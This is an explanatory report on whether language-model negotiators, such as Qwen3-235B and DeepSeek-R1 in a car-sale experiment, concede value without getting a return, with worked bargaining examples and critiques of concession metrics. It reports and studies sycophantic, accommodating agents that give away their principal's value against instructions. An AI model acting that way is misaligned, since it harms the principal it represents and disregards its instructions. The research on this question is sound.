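# Whether language-model negotiators concede without gaining value in return

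## What does it mean to concede without gaining value in return?

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now negotiate on someone's behalf. For example, a firm can give a model its goals and limits, and the model then writes offers, answers counteroffers and decides when to accept. The firm is the model's principal, and the other party, human or machine, is the counterpart.

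Several research groups report that language-model negotiators concede without gaining value in return. The most direct evidence comes from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of agents bargained over the sale of a car and the sellers showed a pattern of "uncompensated" concessions. The agents ran on two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1.

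In this report, a concession is a change in an agent's offer that makes the offer better for the counterpart. It is uncompensated if the agent loses value by it and gets no gain on another term, then or later, that makes up for the loss. Applying this definition requires a common scale for terms as different as a warranty, a delivery date and a sum of money, which bargaining theory provides.

### What a deal is worth

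The simplest bargain is over a single price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, illustrate it with a one-kilogram bag of rice. The buyer can get the same rice elsewhere for $2, and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1. These two figures are the parties' reservation prices. More generally, a party's reservation value is the worst outcome it should accept rather than walk away. Any price between $1 and $2 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and that range is called the zone of possible agreement. The surplus is the two sides' total gain from a deal, measured against their reservation values. Here it is $1 at any price in the zone. At $1.80, for example, the seller gets 80 cents of it and the buyer gets 20 cents.

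Most commercial bargains include terms other than price. The usual way to handle them is with a utility function, which scores every possible deal for each party. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, in which each term's weight reflects how much the party cares about it. Cosentino and colleagues used a weighted sum for their car sale, which has ten terms, including price, down payment and colour.

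Three terms are enough to see how it works. Suppose a seller gains 4 points for every extra $1,000 of price, loses 3 by adding a warranty and loses 6 by delivering fast. The buyer loses 4 points for every extra $1,000, gains 8 from the warranty and gains 2 from fast delivery. With *p* for the price in thousands of dollars, and *w* and *f* equal to 1 if the deal includes the warranty or fast delivery and 0 if it does not, the two scores are:

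- Seller: 4*p* − 3*w* − 6*f*
- Buyer: −4*p* + 8*w* + 2*f*

The two parties' points can be added together in this example because a point is worth $250 to each of them. Such a sum is not normally meaningful, since each person's scale is arbitrary.

The seller will not accept less than $20,000 for the bare car, and the buyer will not pay more than $23,000. The zone of possible agreement is $3,000 wide, so the surplus is 12 points. If they have reached $21,500, with no warranty and ordinary delivery, each side is 6 points above its reservation value.

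### Three ways to give ground

From that position the seller can improve the offer in several ways. The table compares three of them.

| Seller's move | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Change in joint total | Points above reservation value afterwards (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the warranty free | −3 | +8 | +5 | 3, 14 |
| Adds the warranty for $1,000 more | +1 | +4 | +5 | 7, 10 |
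| Adds fast delivery free | −6 | +2 | −4 | 0, 8 |

All three are concessions, since each leaves the buyer with a better offer than before. The free warranty creates value, because the buyer gains more than the seller loses, but all of that value goes to the buyer and the seller ends up worse off. Selling the warranty for $1,000 creates the same amount of value and leaves both sides better off. Free fast delivery destroys value, because the seller loses 6 points while the buyer gains only 2, and it leaves the seller with no gain from the sale.

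The paid warranty is a case of logrolling, which means giving way on a term one cares little about in exchange for a term one cares more about. The Program on Negotiation's *Business Skills*, a guide from a centre at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a client who offers a contractor half the payment upfront in return for rapid delivery. The weights determine how much the seller of the car should ask for the warranty. Any price above $750 covers the seller's cost, and any price below $2,000 still leaves the buyer better off. A seller who accepts $500 has received something but is still a point worse off, so the concession counts as uncompensated. No price works for fast delivery, because the seller would need at least $1,500 and the buyer would pay at most $500, so the deal should leave it out.

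Economists often judge a deal by whether it is Pareto-efficient, which means that no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. The bare car at $21,500 is not efficient, because adding the warranty for $1,000 would help both sides. Selling the car with a free warranty is efficient, because changing the price would only move points from one party to the other. So an agent can reach an efficient agreement and still give away its principal's share of the value.

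The Nash bargaining solution is the standard reference point for how two parties should share the gains from a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. He set conditions for a reasonable outcome: no other available deal should be better for both, the two should gain equally if their positions are symmetrical, and removing options they would not have chosen anyway should change nothing. The only outcome that meets these conditions is the one with the largest product of the two parties' gains over no deal. When both can pay in money and each values every extra dollar as much as the last, they make equal money profits.

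In the car example, the product of the two sides' gains is largest at $22,875 with the warranty, where each side gains 8.5 points and the product is 72.25. The paid warranty at $1,000 is close, at 7 × 10 = 70. A score that combines both sides' gains can rise even when one side loses. The free warranty scores 3 × 14 = 42, which is higher than the 36 for the bare car the parties started from, even though it halves the seller's gain.

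Nash's own example shows why judging a deal item by item can mislead. Two people, Bill and Jack, have no money and can only swap belongings. In the solution, Bill hands over, among other things, a ball worth 2 points to him and only 1 to Jack. Taken alone, that looks as foolish as the free fast delivery. Weiß and Helmedag (2007) worked through the possible swaps in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange* to explain why he does it. Bill gives up a book, a whip, the ball and a bat, together worth 8 points to him, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife worth 20 to him. He gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. Giving up the ball raises Jack's share, and Bill has no way to do that at a smaller loss to himself. Weiß and Helmedag show that once the two can pay each other, Bill keeps the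 ball and cash raises Jack's share instead. A car sale always has a price to adjust, so the free fast delivery is hard to defend in the same way.

### When giving something away makes sense

Professional negotiators often concede without getting anything in return, and they are often right to. The most common reason is that a concession now can bring a return later. Most people feel some obligation to repay what they have received, so a seller who includes the warranty for free may later find the buyer more flexible about the price. In the example, a later price rise of $750 would cover the cost of the warranty.

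A concession does not automatically bring one in return. In *Four Strategies for Making Concessions in Negotiation*, the negotiation scholar Malhotra warns that counterparts have a motive to overlook concessions, because noticing them would create an obligation. He advises negotiators to point out that the concession is a sacrifice, stress its value to the other side, and say what they want back. In his example, a project manager at an IT firm lowers her price and at the same time asks for an extra month on each milestone. Where trust is low or the parties will never meet again, he recommends making the concession explicitly conditional on a return. But he also thinks that a negotiator who demands an immediate return for every concession seems self-serving and erodes trust. On that view, an agent that never gave anything for free would also be a poor negotiator.

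Price concessions made without getting anything in return can also work as a signal. The Program on Negotiation describes a 2021 study by Kian Siong Tey and colleagues in which people negotiated an apartment's rent with a scripted landlord. Participants made higher counteroffers when the landlord came down in shrinking steps, from $1,500 to $1,300, then $1,225, then $1,200, than when the landlord made the same $300 reduction in equal steps or all at once. Shrinking steps suggest that the landlord is close to the limit.

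A concession can also keep the talks from collapsing. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023), 173 people negotiated by chat to buy a factory. The buyer could build a new one for €30 million and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so there was plenty of room for a deal. The seller was an experimenter following a script, who matched the participant's concessions in some negotiations and gave back less in others. Negotiations were more likely to break down when the seller gave back less. The researchers attributed this more to the value participants were losing than to the seller's breach of the norm of returning favours. If that is right, a seller who has to concede something to save a deal should pick whatever the counterpart values most relative to its cost, which in the car example is the warranty by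 a wide margin.

The free warranty cuts the seller's gain from 6 points to 3. Since the seller gains nothing without a deal, offering the warranty raises its expected gain only if doing so more than doubles the chance of agreement. Raising that chance from 40% to 90% would increase the expected gain from 2.4 points to 2.7, but raising it from 70% to 100% would reduce the expected gain from 4.2 points to 3. If a deal falls below the seller's reservation value, the seller does better by walking away. Mertes and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced negotiators often accepted such deals.

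Some principals care about more than getting the best terms. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, pooled 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hard bargaining brought better economic results, while soft bargaining brought better social and emotional ones. A shop that depends on returning customers may sensibly give up some economic gain for goodwill. If it values the buyer's goodwill at more than 3 points, it gains by giving the free warranty.

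That defence does not apply to the agents in the car-sale experiment. Their utility covered ten contract terms, which did not include goodwill, and Cosentino and colleagues had instructed both sides not to give away things they wanted without getting something back. But the instructions also stressed that reaching a deal is important and that any deal above the reservation value is better than none, so an agent that conceded to save the sale was at least partly following them.

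One free warranty in a transcript therefore proves very little. The criticism of language-model agents concerns the whole negotiation, so checking it means following the offers to the end to see whether the agent got anything in return. Suppose the seller adds the warranty for nothing, and three turns later the buyer agrees to pay $1,000 more. The seller has then been compensated for the warranty, though late. Suppose instead that the seller follows the free warranty with a $500 discount and then adds fast delivery to close the sale. The seller loses 3 points on the warranty, 2 on the discount and 6 on the delivery, so if it started 6 points above its reservation value, it signs a deal 5 points below it.

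### Whose money it is

The free warranty raises the two parties' combined score by 5 points, but it costs the seller's principal $750, or $750,000 over a thousand such sales. Nobody else has grounds to complain when a person sells their own car cheaply to a stranger, but an agent that sells cheaply is being generous with its principal's money. The principal might well approve, though that is the principal's decision, and an agent instructed to get the best terms does not have that approval.

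This became a bigger concern when firms began to use language models in procurement, contracting and sales. While chatbots mainly answered questions, an accommodating manner did not directly cost anyone money. If agents reliably give way, counterparts can learn to exploit them, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues raise the same worry about automated traders in general. According to Cosentino and colleagues, most earlier studies of negotiating models looked at final results such as prices, deal rates and welfare. Welfare does not distinguish the free warranty from the paid one, because both come to 17 points.

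An agent might concede this way for three reasons. The first is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the other party at the expense of accuracy or its task, so that the agent gives way because the counterpart pushed. The second is a cooperative bias, a tendency to choose outcomes that are good for others or fair to all, even when told to maximise its own outcome. The third, which Cosentino and colleagues favour, is weak planning over several turns, where the agent makes a reasonable first concession but never follows up to get something in return.

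## How is an uncompensated concession measured?

Most studies of language-model negotiators have scored the final contract, which is easier than scoring the offers that led to it. But the final contract can't show whether a concession brought anything in return.

### What the final contract shows

The simplest outcome measure is the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. The surplus share is the fraction of the surplus each side captures. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a sale at price *p* between a seller with reservation price *s* and a buyer with reservation price *b*. The seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) and the buyer's is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*).

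Researchers also plot a deal as a point on a graph, with one party's gain on each axis, and measure how far it lies from the Pareto frontier (the set of all efficient deals) or from the Nash solution. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) scores bargains between people and a humanoid robot by their straight-line distance to the Nash solution.

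For the car sale in the opening example, the measures come out as follows. Distances are in points.

| Deal | Seller's share of the joint gain | Distance to Pareto frontier | Distance to Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare car at $21,500 | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Free warranty | 18% | 0 | 7.8 |
| Warranty for $1,000 more | 41% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Free fast delivery | 0% | 6.4 | 8.5 |

All four rows are deals, so they count equally toward the deal rate. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a single price with a simulated counterpart. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 closed nearly all the possible deals (99.9% and 99.3%), but captured 52% and 70% of the surplus in those they closed.

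The distance to the Pareto frontier is zero whether the seller charges for the warranty or gives it away. The distance to the Nash solution differs between those two deals, but it doesn't show which side gained more. A seller who got $24,250 for the car with the warranty would gain 14 points and the buyer 3, and that deal is the same distance from the Nash solution as the one with the free warranty.

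The surplus share shows that a seller with 18% did badly, but not how it happened. Suppose the final contract is the car with the warranty and ordinary delivery at $21,500. The seller may have first offered the bare car at that price, then added the warranty without getting anything in return, losing 3 points. It may instead have offered fast delivery at that price and then swapped it for the warranty, a trade that gains the seller 3 points and the buyer 6. Or it may have opened with the final contract and the buyer accepted at once, so the seller made no concession and its mistake was the opening offer. Every outcome measure gives these three negotiations the same score because they end in the same contract.

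Cosentino and colleagues argue that outcomes alone cannot distinguish a language model that uses its knowledge of the counterpart strategically from one that simply accommodates the counterpart, so they also score each turn. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov (2011) made a similar criticism of how earlier negotiating software was evaluated in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*.

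### How Cosentino and colleagues score a turn

To score a turn, researchers first need to know what the agent offered, but a price in free text may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. Their agents make offers through a separate command. The agents in the car-sale experiment write a short message followed by a structured list of terms.

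Cosentino and colleagues then put all ten terms on a common scale. Continuous terms, such as price and delivery time, run from 0 to 1 across the range of values open to the agent. The seller's price can be anywhere from $25,000 to $55,000, so an extra $1,000 raises the scaled value by about 0.033. A yes/no term, such as accessories, is 0 or 1. A term with several options, such as the model of the car, gets a separate 0-or-1 feature for each option.

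The researchers also need to know what the agent thinks the counterpart wants. Both models in the study write out their reasoning before they answer. Another language model reads this reasoning and lists the features it mentions, each with a direction *d*. For example, *d* is −1 for price if the seller writes that the buyer wants a lower price, and +1 for accessories if it writes that the buyer wants accessories. The researchers know the buyer's real weights, and they count a belief as correct if the feature is among the buyer's most heavily weighted ones and the direction is right.

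The concession score *c* combines the beliefs with the offers. For each feature in the trace, it multiplies *d* by Δ, the change in the agent's own offer since its previous turn. The product is positive if the offer moved the way the agent thinks the counterpart would like. The score adds up the positive products and ignores the negative ones:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

Own-gain, written *g*, measures whether the same new offer moves the agent's own priorities in its favour. It takes the *K* features with the largest weights in the agent's utility function, multiplies each change by the sign of its weight, and averages:

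*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(weight) × Δ

On this account, an agent that trades well should have positive *c* and positive *g* in the same turn. Cosentino and colleagues therefore compare average own-gain on turns where *c* is positive with the average on the remaining turns. They found that the average on concession turns was typically near zero or negative.

A third score, belief-action alignment, concerns where an offer stands and not how it has changed. For a feature with scaled value *v*, it is:

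*a* = *d* × (*v* − 0.5)

A seller that believes the buyer wants a low price might ask for $31,000, which is a fifth of the way up the seller's range. Its alignment is then −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.3, which counts as accommodating. If it asks for $49,000 instead, its alignment is −0.3, which counts as withholding.

### What the scores make of the warranty

The car example is a simple test because the real gains and losses are known. Suppose the seller's trace correctly mentions everything the buyer wants, the warranty and fast delivery are yes/no terms, and a price change is measured as a fraction of $30,000. Cosentino and colleagues' definition doesn't specify what *K* covers, so let it cover all three terms.

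| Seller's move | Change for seller | Change for buyer | *c* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the warranty free | −3 | +8 | 1 | −0.333 |
| Adds the warranty for $1,000 more | +1 | +4 | 1 | −0.322 |
| Adds fast delivery free | −6 | +2 | 1 | −0.333 |
| Cuts the price by $750 | −3 | +3 | 0.025 | −0.008 |

The free warranty and the paid warranty are almost indistinguishable by these measures. In both cases *c* is 1, because the price increase goes against the buyer and *c* ignores it. Own-gain, *g*, is also negative in both cases, although the seller profits from the paid warranty. The seller breaks even at a warranty price of $750 but would have to charge $30,000 before *g* reached zero.

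A smaller *K* helps, but it can miss a concession. Price has by far the largest weight in this example once it is on the common scale, because its full range is worth 120 points. If *K* is 1, own-gain covers only price, so the paid warranty scores +0.033 and the free warranty scores zero, as if the seller had given nothing away.

### Problems with scoring turn by turn

Cosentino and colleagues do not raise the objections that follow. They come from working through the formulas.

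The problem with the warranty arises because neither score weights features by how much they matter. Own-gain uses only the sign of each weight, so free fast delivery gets the same score as the free warranty even though it costs the seller twice as much. A switch from no to yes always counts as a full unit, but a change in price almost never does, so a $750 discount gets one fortieth of the warranty's score even though it costs the seller the same amount.

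The car example exaggerates the problem because price matters so much more in it than anything else, but the problem remains with the closer weights used in the actual experiment. In one trial, the seller's three largest weights were 0.62 on price, 0.38 on selling a Sedan and 0.28 on an annual service plan. If this seller gives up the Sedan for a higher price, it breaks even at an increase of about $18,400, ignoring the small negative weight on the replacement model. An increase of $20,000 therefore makes the trade profitable, but *g* over those three features is −0.11. The seller's price range starts at $25,000 and the buyer's ends at $45,000, so $20,000 is the largest possible increase. No swap of the Sedan for money alone could therefore score above zero, however good it was for the seller. Conversely, a seller who cuts the price by $20,000 to get its preferred model loses a little by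 the trade but scores +0.11.

A different problem arises because negotiators usually open near their ideal contract. An agent that starts at its ideal can only move to offers that are worth less to it. Any compensation comes through the counterpart's offers, but *g* covers only the agent's own.

Suppose the seller asks $22,500 for the bare car and the buyer bids $21,000. The seller adds the warranty without raising its price, and the buyer accepts. The seller ends 7 points above its reservation value, the same as with the paid warranty in the original example, but its only move has an own-gain of −0.333. A much weaker seller might add the warranty and also drop to the buyer's $21,000. It would end 1 point above its reservation value, with an own-gain of −0.35. So even a perfect bargainer would have negative own-gain on many turns, and its score would be close to a poor bargainer's.

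Late returns cause a similar error. If the seller adds the warranty now and raises its price by $1,000 two turns later, the average own-gain on concession turns includes the seller's loss from the warranty but not its gain from the higher price, which comes on a non-concession turn. Comparing concession turns with other turns partly guards against this, since late returns should raise the average on the other turns, but it doesn't match each return to a specific concession.

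Relying on reasoning traces also means that *c* measures what the agent believes it is conceding. If the seller adds free accessories without mentioning in its trace that the buyer wants them, *c* is zero. If it wrongly believes the buyer wants a truck and offers one, *c* is positive even though the buyer may be worse off. Even when the agent's beliefs are correct, a positive *c* does not guarantee a concession in the ordinary sense. If a seller adds the warranty but raises the price by $3,000, the buyer is 4 points worse off and *c* is still 1.

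The rules for completing offers may have added to the number of apparent gifts. From the sixth turn, once an offer had been made, agents were instructed to list only the terms they wanted to change, with the rest filled in from the other side's offer. If a buyer asks for accessories and a lower price, and the seller replies with only a new price, the seller's offer now includes the accessories. If the scoring used these completed offers, it would record a gift that the seller may never have decided to make. The seller's principal would still lose value, but through the agent's inattention to the form rather than its generosity.

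Alignment is hard to interpret because 0.5 is not a neutral point. The midpoint of the seller's price range is $40,000, while the midpoint of the buyer's range, $20,000 to $45,000, is $32,500. If each side's offers are scaled within its own range, any price between those two midpoints counts as accommodating for both sides. Delivery is even more lopsided. The seller's range is 7 to 60 days and the buyer cannot go beyond 30, so the seller counts as accommodating at every date the buyer could accept.

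A negative average own-gain is weak evidence on its own that an agent gave something away for nothing, but the scores still have some value. Own-gain can be positive, as it was, slightly, for DeepSeek-R1 buyers in one of the conditions. Comparisons are also safer than absolute levels. If sellers who know the buyer's priorities have lower own-gain than sellers who don't, the flaws in the formula affect both groups and may partly cancel out. They may not cancel out fully, because informed sellers may mention more of the buyer's wishes in their traces, which changes which turns count as concessions.

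### How fast an agent gives way

When the only term is price, no other term can compensate for a concession, and researchers often measure pace instead. Bergemann and colleagues use a concession rate, the fraction of its remaining room that an agent gives up in a round. For a seller whose price falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, it is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *s*)

A seller with a reservation price of $20,000 who drops from $23,000 to $22,400 has given up $600 of the $3,000 it could concede, a rate of 20%. At the same rate, its next two cuts would be $480 and $384. A steady rate therefore produces shrinking cuts, the pattern that led people in the apartment-rent study to make higher counteroffers.

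The concession rate doesn't account for the agent's opening offer. A seller with a reservation price of $20,000 who opens at $20,100 and never moves has a concession rate of zero, despite giving away nearly all the possible gain at the start. Bergemann and colleagues also report opening aggressiveness, which for a seller is the opening price divided by the reservation price. This ratio is 1.15 for an opening of $23,000 and 1.005 for one of $20,100. They also count how many rounds the agent keeps negotiating.

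Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, describe the whole path of offers with a curve. Older work on automated negotiation often used a power law, in which a single exponent determines whether an agent gives way early or late. Shah and colleagues wanted a shape that could also show an agent holding firm, giving way in the middle and then holding firm again. They chose the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1:

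*y* = *m* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *h*)

Here *y* is the offer in round *x*. The offers stay within *b* of a central value *m*. The size of *a* determines how abruptly they change, and its sign gives the direction. They change fastest at round *h*/*a*. Shah and colleagues fit separate curves to the buyer and the seller in each negotiation. They write *d* for *m* and *c* for *h*, but those letters already have other meanings in the turn-level scores.

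Shah and colleagues derive two numbers from the fit. One is burstiness, the peak speed of concession, which equals |*a*| × *b* on the fitted curve. A seller whose offers fall from about $23,000 to $20,000 with |*a*| = 1 is dropping its price by $1,500 a round at its fastest. Before multiplying *a* and *b*, they rescale each to run between 0 and 1 across all their negotiations, so burstiness is a relative score, and one extreme negotiation in the sample would change the scores of the others.

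The Concession-Rigidity Index, or CRI, is meant to capture how much of the negotiation falls outside the burst. With *T* rounds in total, it is:

CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*)

With |*a*| = 1 and six rounds, the burst lasts 1.32 rounds and the index is 0.78. With |*a*| = 0.3, the burst lasts 4.4 rounds and the index is 0.27. Shah and colleagues describe index values near 1 as rigid and those near 0 as steady conceding.

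The derivation of 1.32 contains an error. The paper defines the burst as the period when the agent moves at more than half its top speed, but that definition gives a width of 1.76/|*a*|. 1.32 comes from the distance between the two points where the curve bends most sharply, at which the speed is two-thirds of the maximum. Contrary to the paper, the index can also fall below zero if the agent concedes slowly enough. For example, it is −0.1 when |*a*| = 0.2 and there are six rounds.

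More important for measuring concessions, the index contains neither *b* nor *m*. A seller who gives up $3,000 in one sudden drop can score 0.78, and so can one who gives up $100 the same way. A seller rated as rigid may therefore have made the larger concession. The paper's results section also describes rigidity differently, as the fraction of turns on which an agent repeats an offer or refuses to concede. An appendix proposes a variant that counts the time spent below a chosen fraction of top speed. This variant also ignores the span of the concession, contrary to the appendix's claim, because dividing by top speed cancels *b*.

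The data are also thin, because the negotiations averaged between about five and six turns and each fit estimates four parameters from a handful of offers. Shah and colleagues took the median of the fitted parameters for each model, which reduces the effect of a few bad fits, but so few offers can still hardly determine each curve. The scores are useful for comparing when people and models concede, but they don't measure whether the other side gave anything in return.

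### What a better measure would need

The most direct way to fix own-gain is to use the weights themselves instead of their signs, and to add up all the features instead of averaging the top few. For a weighted-sum utility like the one in the car sale, this gives the exact change in the agent's utility, which is −3 for the free warranty and +1 for the paid one. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of people negotiating with an AI system over several terms, takes roughly this approach, measuring a concession as the fall in the player's own payoff on that turn.

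Researchers could also use both sides' true utilities, as Hindriks and colleagues did. Their scheme, which Keskin and colleagues still use, classifies each move by how it changes each side's utility compared with the mover's previous offer. A move is a "concession" if the mover loses and the counterpart gains, "fortunate" if both gain, and "unfortunate" if both lose. This definition of concession is narrower than any improvement for the counterpart. Under it, the free warranty is a concession and the paid warranty is fortunate, so the scheme separates two moves that *c* and *g* do not distinguish. The scheme also identifies mistakes that hurt both sides. In a dispute between New York City and a police union, for example, both sides wanted to fire the police commissioner, so giving way on that point would have been unfortunate.

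Better scoring of single turns would still miss returns that come later or from the other side, so the measure has to cover the whole negotiation and include the counterpart's offers. In the example where the seller asks $22,500 and the buyer bids $21,000, the seller's opening offer is worth 10 points to it and the final contract is worth 7, so the seller gave up 3. The buyer's first bid was worth 4 points to the seller, so the seller gained 3 from the buyer's movement. The weaker seller, who adds the warranty and accepts $21,000, gives up 9 points and ends with a contract worth 3 points less to it than the buyer's first bid.

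These totals depend on the opening offers. A seller who asked $30,000 and settled on the same contract as the stronger seller would appear to have given up 33 points, most of which it had no chance of getting. To interpret the totals, researchers need to know what a competent bargainer would have scored from the same position against the same counterpart. The car-sale experiment lacks this comparison because language models played both sides. Zhang and colleagues object to that design in general because a poor result may be due to either the agent or the particular model it faced.

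Their own test shows how to build a baseline for comparison. Every model and three simple scripts play the same 1,800 episodes against the same simulated counterpart. The scripts give up 1%, 10% or 30% of their remaining room to concede with each offer. An optimal strategy, calculated from full knowledge of how the simulator works, serves as the upper benchmark. But the test covers only price, so none of its scripts can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

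The "smart" version of the Trade-Off strategy, which Hindriks and colleagues analysed, is an existing script suited to negotiations over several terms. It looks for a change that helps the opponent without reducing its own utility, and gives up a fixed 0.05 of that utility only when it can't find one. Hindriks and colleagues also ran a program that made random offers, as a lower baseline. If the Trade-Off script played the seller in the car sale and its own-gain was as negative as the language models', the low scores would be little evidence against the models. A clearly higher own-gain for the script would make the case against the models much stronger.

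A simpler task would be a good check on the scoring. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains negotiating agents, includes a game where two agents divide three books, two balls and a hat. For one agent, each book and each ball is worth 2 points and the hat is worth 0. For its partner, the hat is worth 6, each ball 2 and the books 0. The first agent loses no points by giving up the hat, so it needs no compensation, but it loses 2 points by giving up a ball. A measure of uncompensated concessions must score these two moves differently.

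People could also provide the reference if they bargained over the same ten terms with the same weights and time limits. The concession score would have to change first, because it uses beliefs that another model extracts from a reasoning trace, and people don't leave one. Replacing those beliefs with the counterpart's true preferences would solve that and put people, scripts and language models on the same scale.

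## Do agents trade one term for another when several are on the table?

An agent that knows what its counterpart wants should be able to use that knowledge to get a better deal. If a seller learns that the buyer cares a great deal about the warranty and hardly at all about the colour, it can charge for the warranty and insist on its own choice of colour. Cosentino and colleagues designed their car sale to test whether language models do this. With the two models they tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, sellers who knew the buyer's priorities did not get better deals than sellers who didn't, but the buyers facing those informed sellers got better deals.

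### The car sale

In each negotiation, the same model played the buyer and the seller. Four of the ten terms were numbers, and each side could accept only a certain range for each.

| Term | Buyer's range | Seller's range | Range open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000–45,000 | $25,000–55,000 | $25,000–45,000 |
| Delivery | 1–30 days | 7–60 days | 7–30 days |
| Down payment | 0–30% | 15–40% | 15–30% |
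| Trade-in allowance | $5,000–15,000 | $0–10,000 | $5,000–10,000 |

The other six are choices of model (sedan, SUV or truck), colour (five options), interior (three grades), warranty (three levels), service plan (three levels) and accessories (with or without).

The researchers drew new random weights for both sides in every trial, within limits. For example, the buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one. For each term with several options, they randomly picked one as the agent's favourite and gave the others negative weights. They picked each side's favourite independently, so a buyer who wanted an SUV could meet a seller who wanted to sell a truck.

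An agent scores 1 for its ideal contract and 0 for the worst contract within its limits. Its reservation value equals the value of that worst contract, so a failed negotiation also scores 0 and every agreement scores at least 0.

Each agent saw its own preferences sorted into critical, important and flexible. An informed agent also saw the counterpart's preferences, sorted the same way, and was advised to treat the critical ones as leverage. It was told to concede things the counterpart wanted only in exchange for something it cared about itself: "Never give them away for free." So informed agents received bargaining advice as well as extra information. The researchers ran 100 trials with Qwen3-235B in each of four conditions.

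| Model | Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Neither | 0.640 | 0.411 | 1.051 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Buyer only | 0.627 | 0.448 | 1.075 | 5% |
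| DeepSeek-R1 | Seller only | 0.710 | 0.395 | 1.105 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 0.681 | 0.440 | 1.120 | 8% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer's score with Qwen rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. A seller that made full use of the list would have produced the reverse, because it would have looked for the contract that was best for itself among those the buyer would barely accept.

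Results from both models support the claim that informing the seller helps the buyer, but the evidence that it hurts the seller is weak for Qwen and close to nil for DeepSeek. With Qwen, the buyer's gain is about 3.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages), so luck is an unlikely explanation. The seller's loss is only about 1.7 standard errors. If the information had no effect, a difference that large in either direction would turn up about one time in eleven. With DeepSeek, the buyer's gain is almost the same size, 0.070, or 2.9 standard errors, but the seller's loss is 0.016, less than half a standard error.

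The total value rose whenever either side received information. In a separate set of trials, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far deals lay from the Pareto frontier. Informing both sides cut the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek, so the agents used the information to shift terms toward the side that valued them more. But when only the seller was informed, all the extra value went to the buyer, as it did with the free warranty in the opening example.

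### What the informed sellers knew

Informed agents mostly described the counterpart's priorities correctly in their reasoning, so the simplest explanation, that the sellers ignored the list, seems unlikely. Their accuracy on the counterpart's five most important terms passed roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation.

In one trial, before either side made an offer, an informed Qwen buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on." In its private reasoning, at least, the buyer used the list as an agent should.

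The 0.7 figure calls for some caution, though. Informed agents could see the counterpart's priorities at every turn, so the figure mostly measures whether they mentioned what they had read. It is also clearest for buyers. The sellers' accuracy rose more slowly, and their failure to profit is what needs explaining. Cosentino and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may have taken in the buyer's preferences less fully, or at least written about them less.

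Judging by their offers, sellers seem to have used what they knew in the buyer's favour. Qwen sellers' offers leaned towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers' offers leaned away from what they believed the seller wanted. Agents' own gain on the turns where they conceded was typically near zero or negative. For both sellers and buyers, it was lowest when only their own side was informed.

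The conditions differ less clearly in the DeepSeek trials. DeepSeek sellers had negative own-gain on concession turns in every condition, and it was about as low when neither side was informed as when only the seller was. Like the Qwen sellers, they made offers that leaned towards the buyer's wishes. DeepSeek buyers also accommodated the seller, which the Qwen buyers did not. When only the seller was informed, DeepSeek buyers made small gains on their own priorities as they conceded.

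Buyers came out ahead of sellers whether they held out, as Qwen buyers did, or accommodated, as DeepSeek buyers did. When neither side was informed, the gap between buyer and seller was 0.204 with Qwen and 0.229 with DeepSeek. If holding out explained the buyers' lead, the gap should have been smaller with DeepSeek, so the lead must come mainly from how sellers behaved or how the experiment worked.

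### What sellers got for giving way

Cosentino and colleagues blame the sellers. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their preferred option 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the term.

A seller could sensibly give way in these conflicts and charge a higher price in return, because price made up only 17% of the buyers' utility, on average, and the categorical terms made up more than half. To see whether sellers did this, the researchers compared final prices in trials where the seller gave way on the model or the interior with those in trials where the buyer did. On average, the prices differed by less than $1,000.

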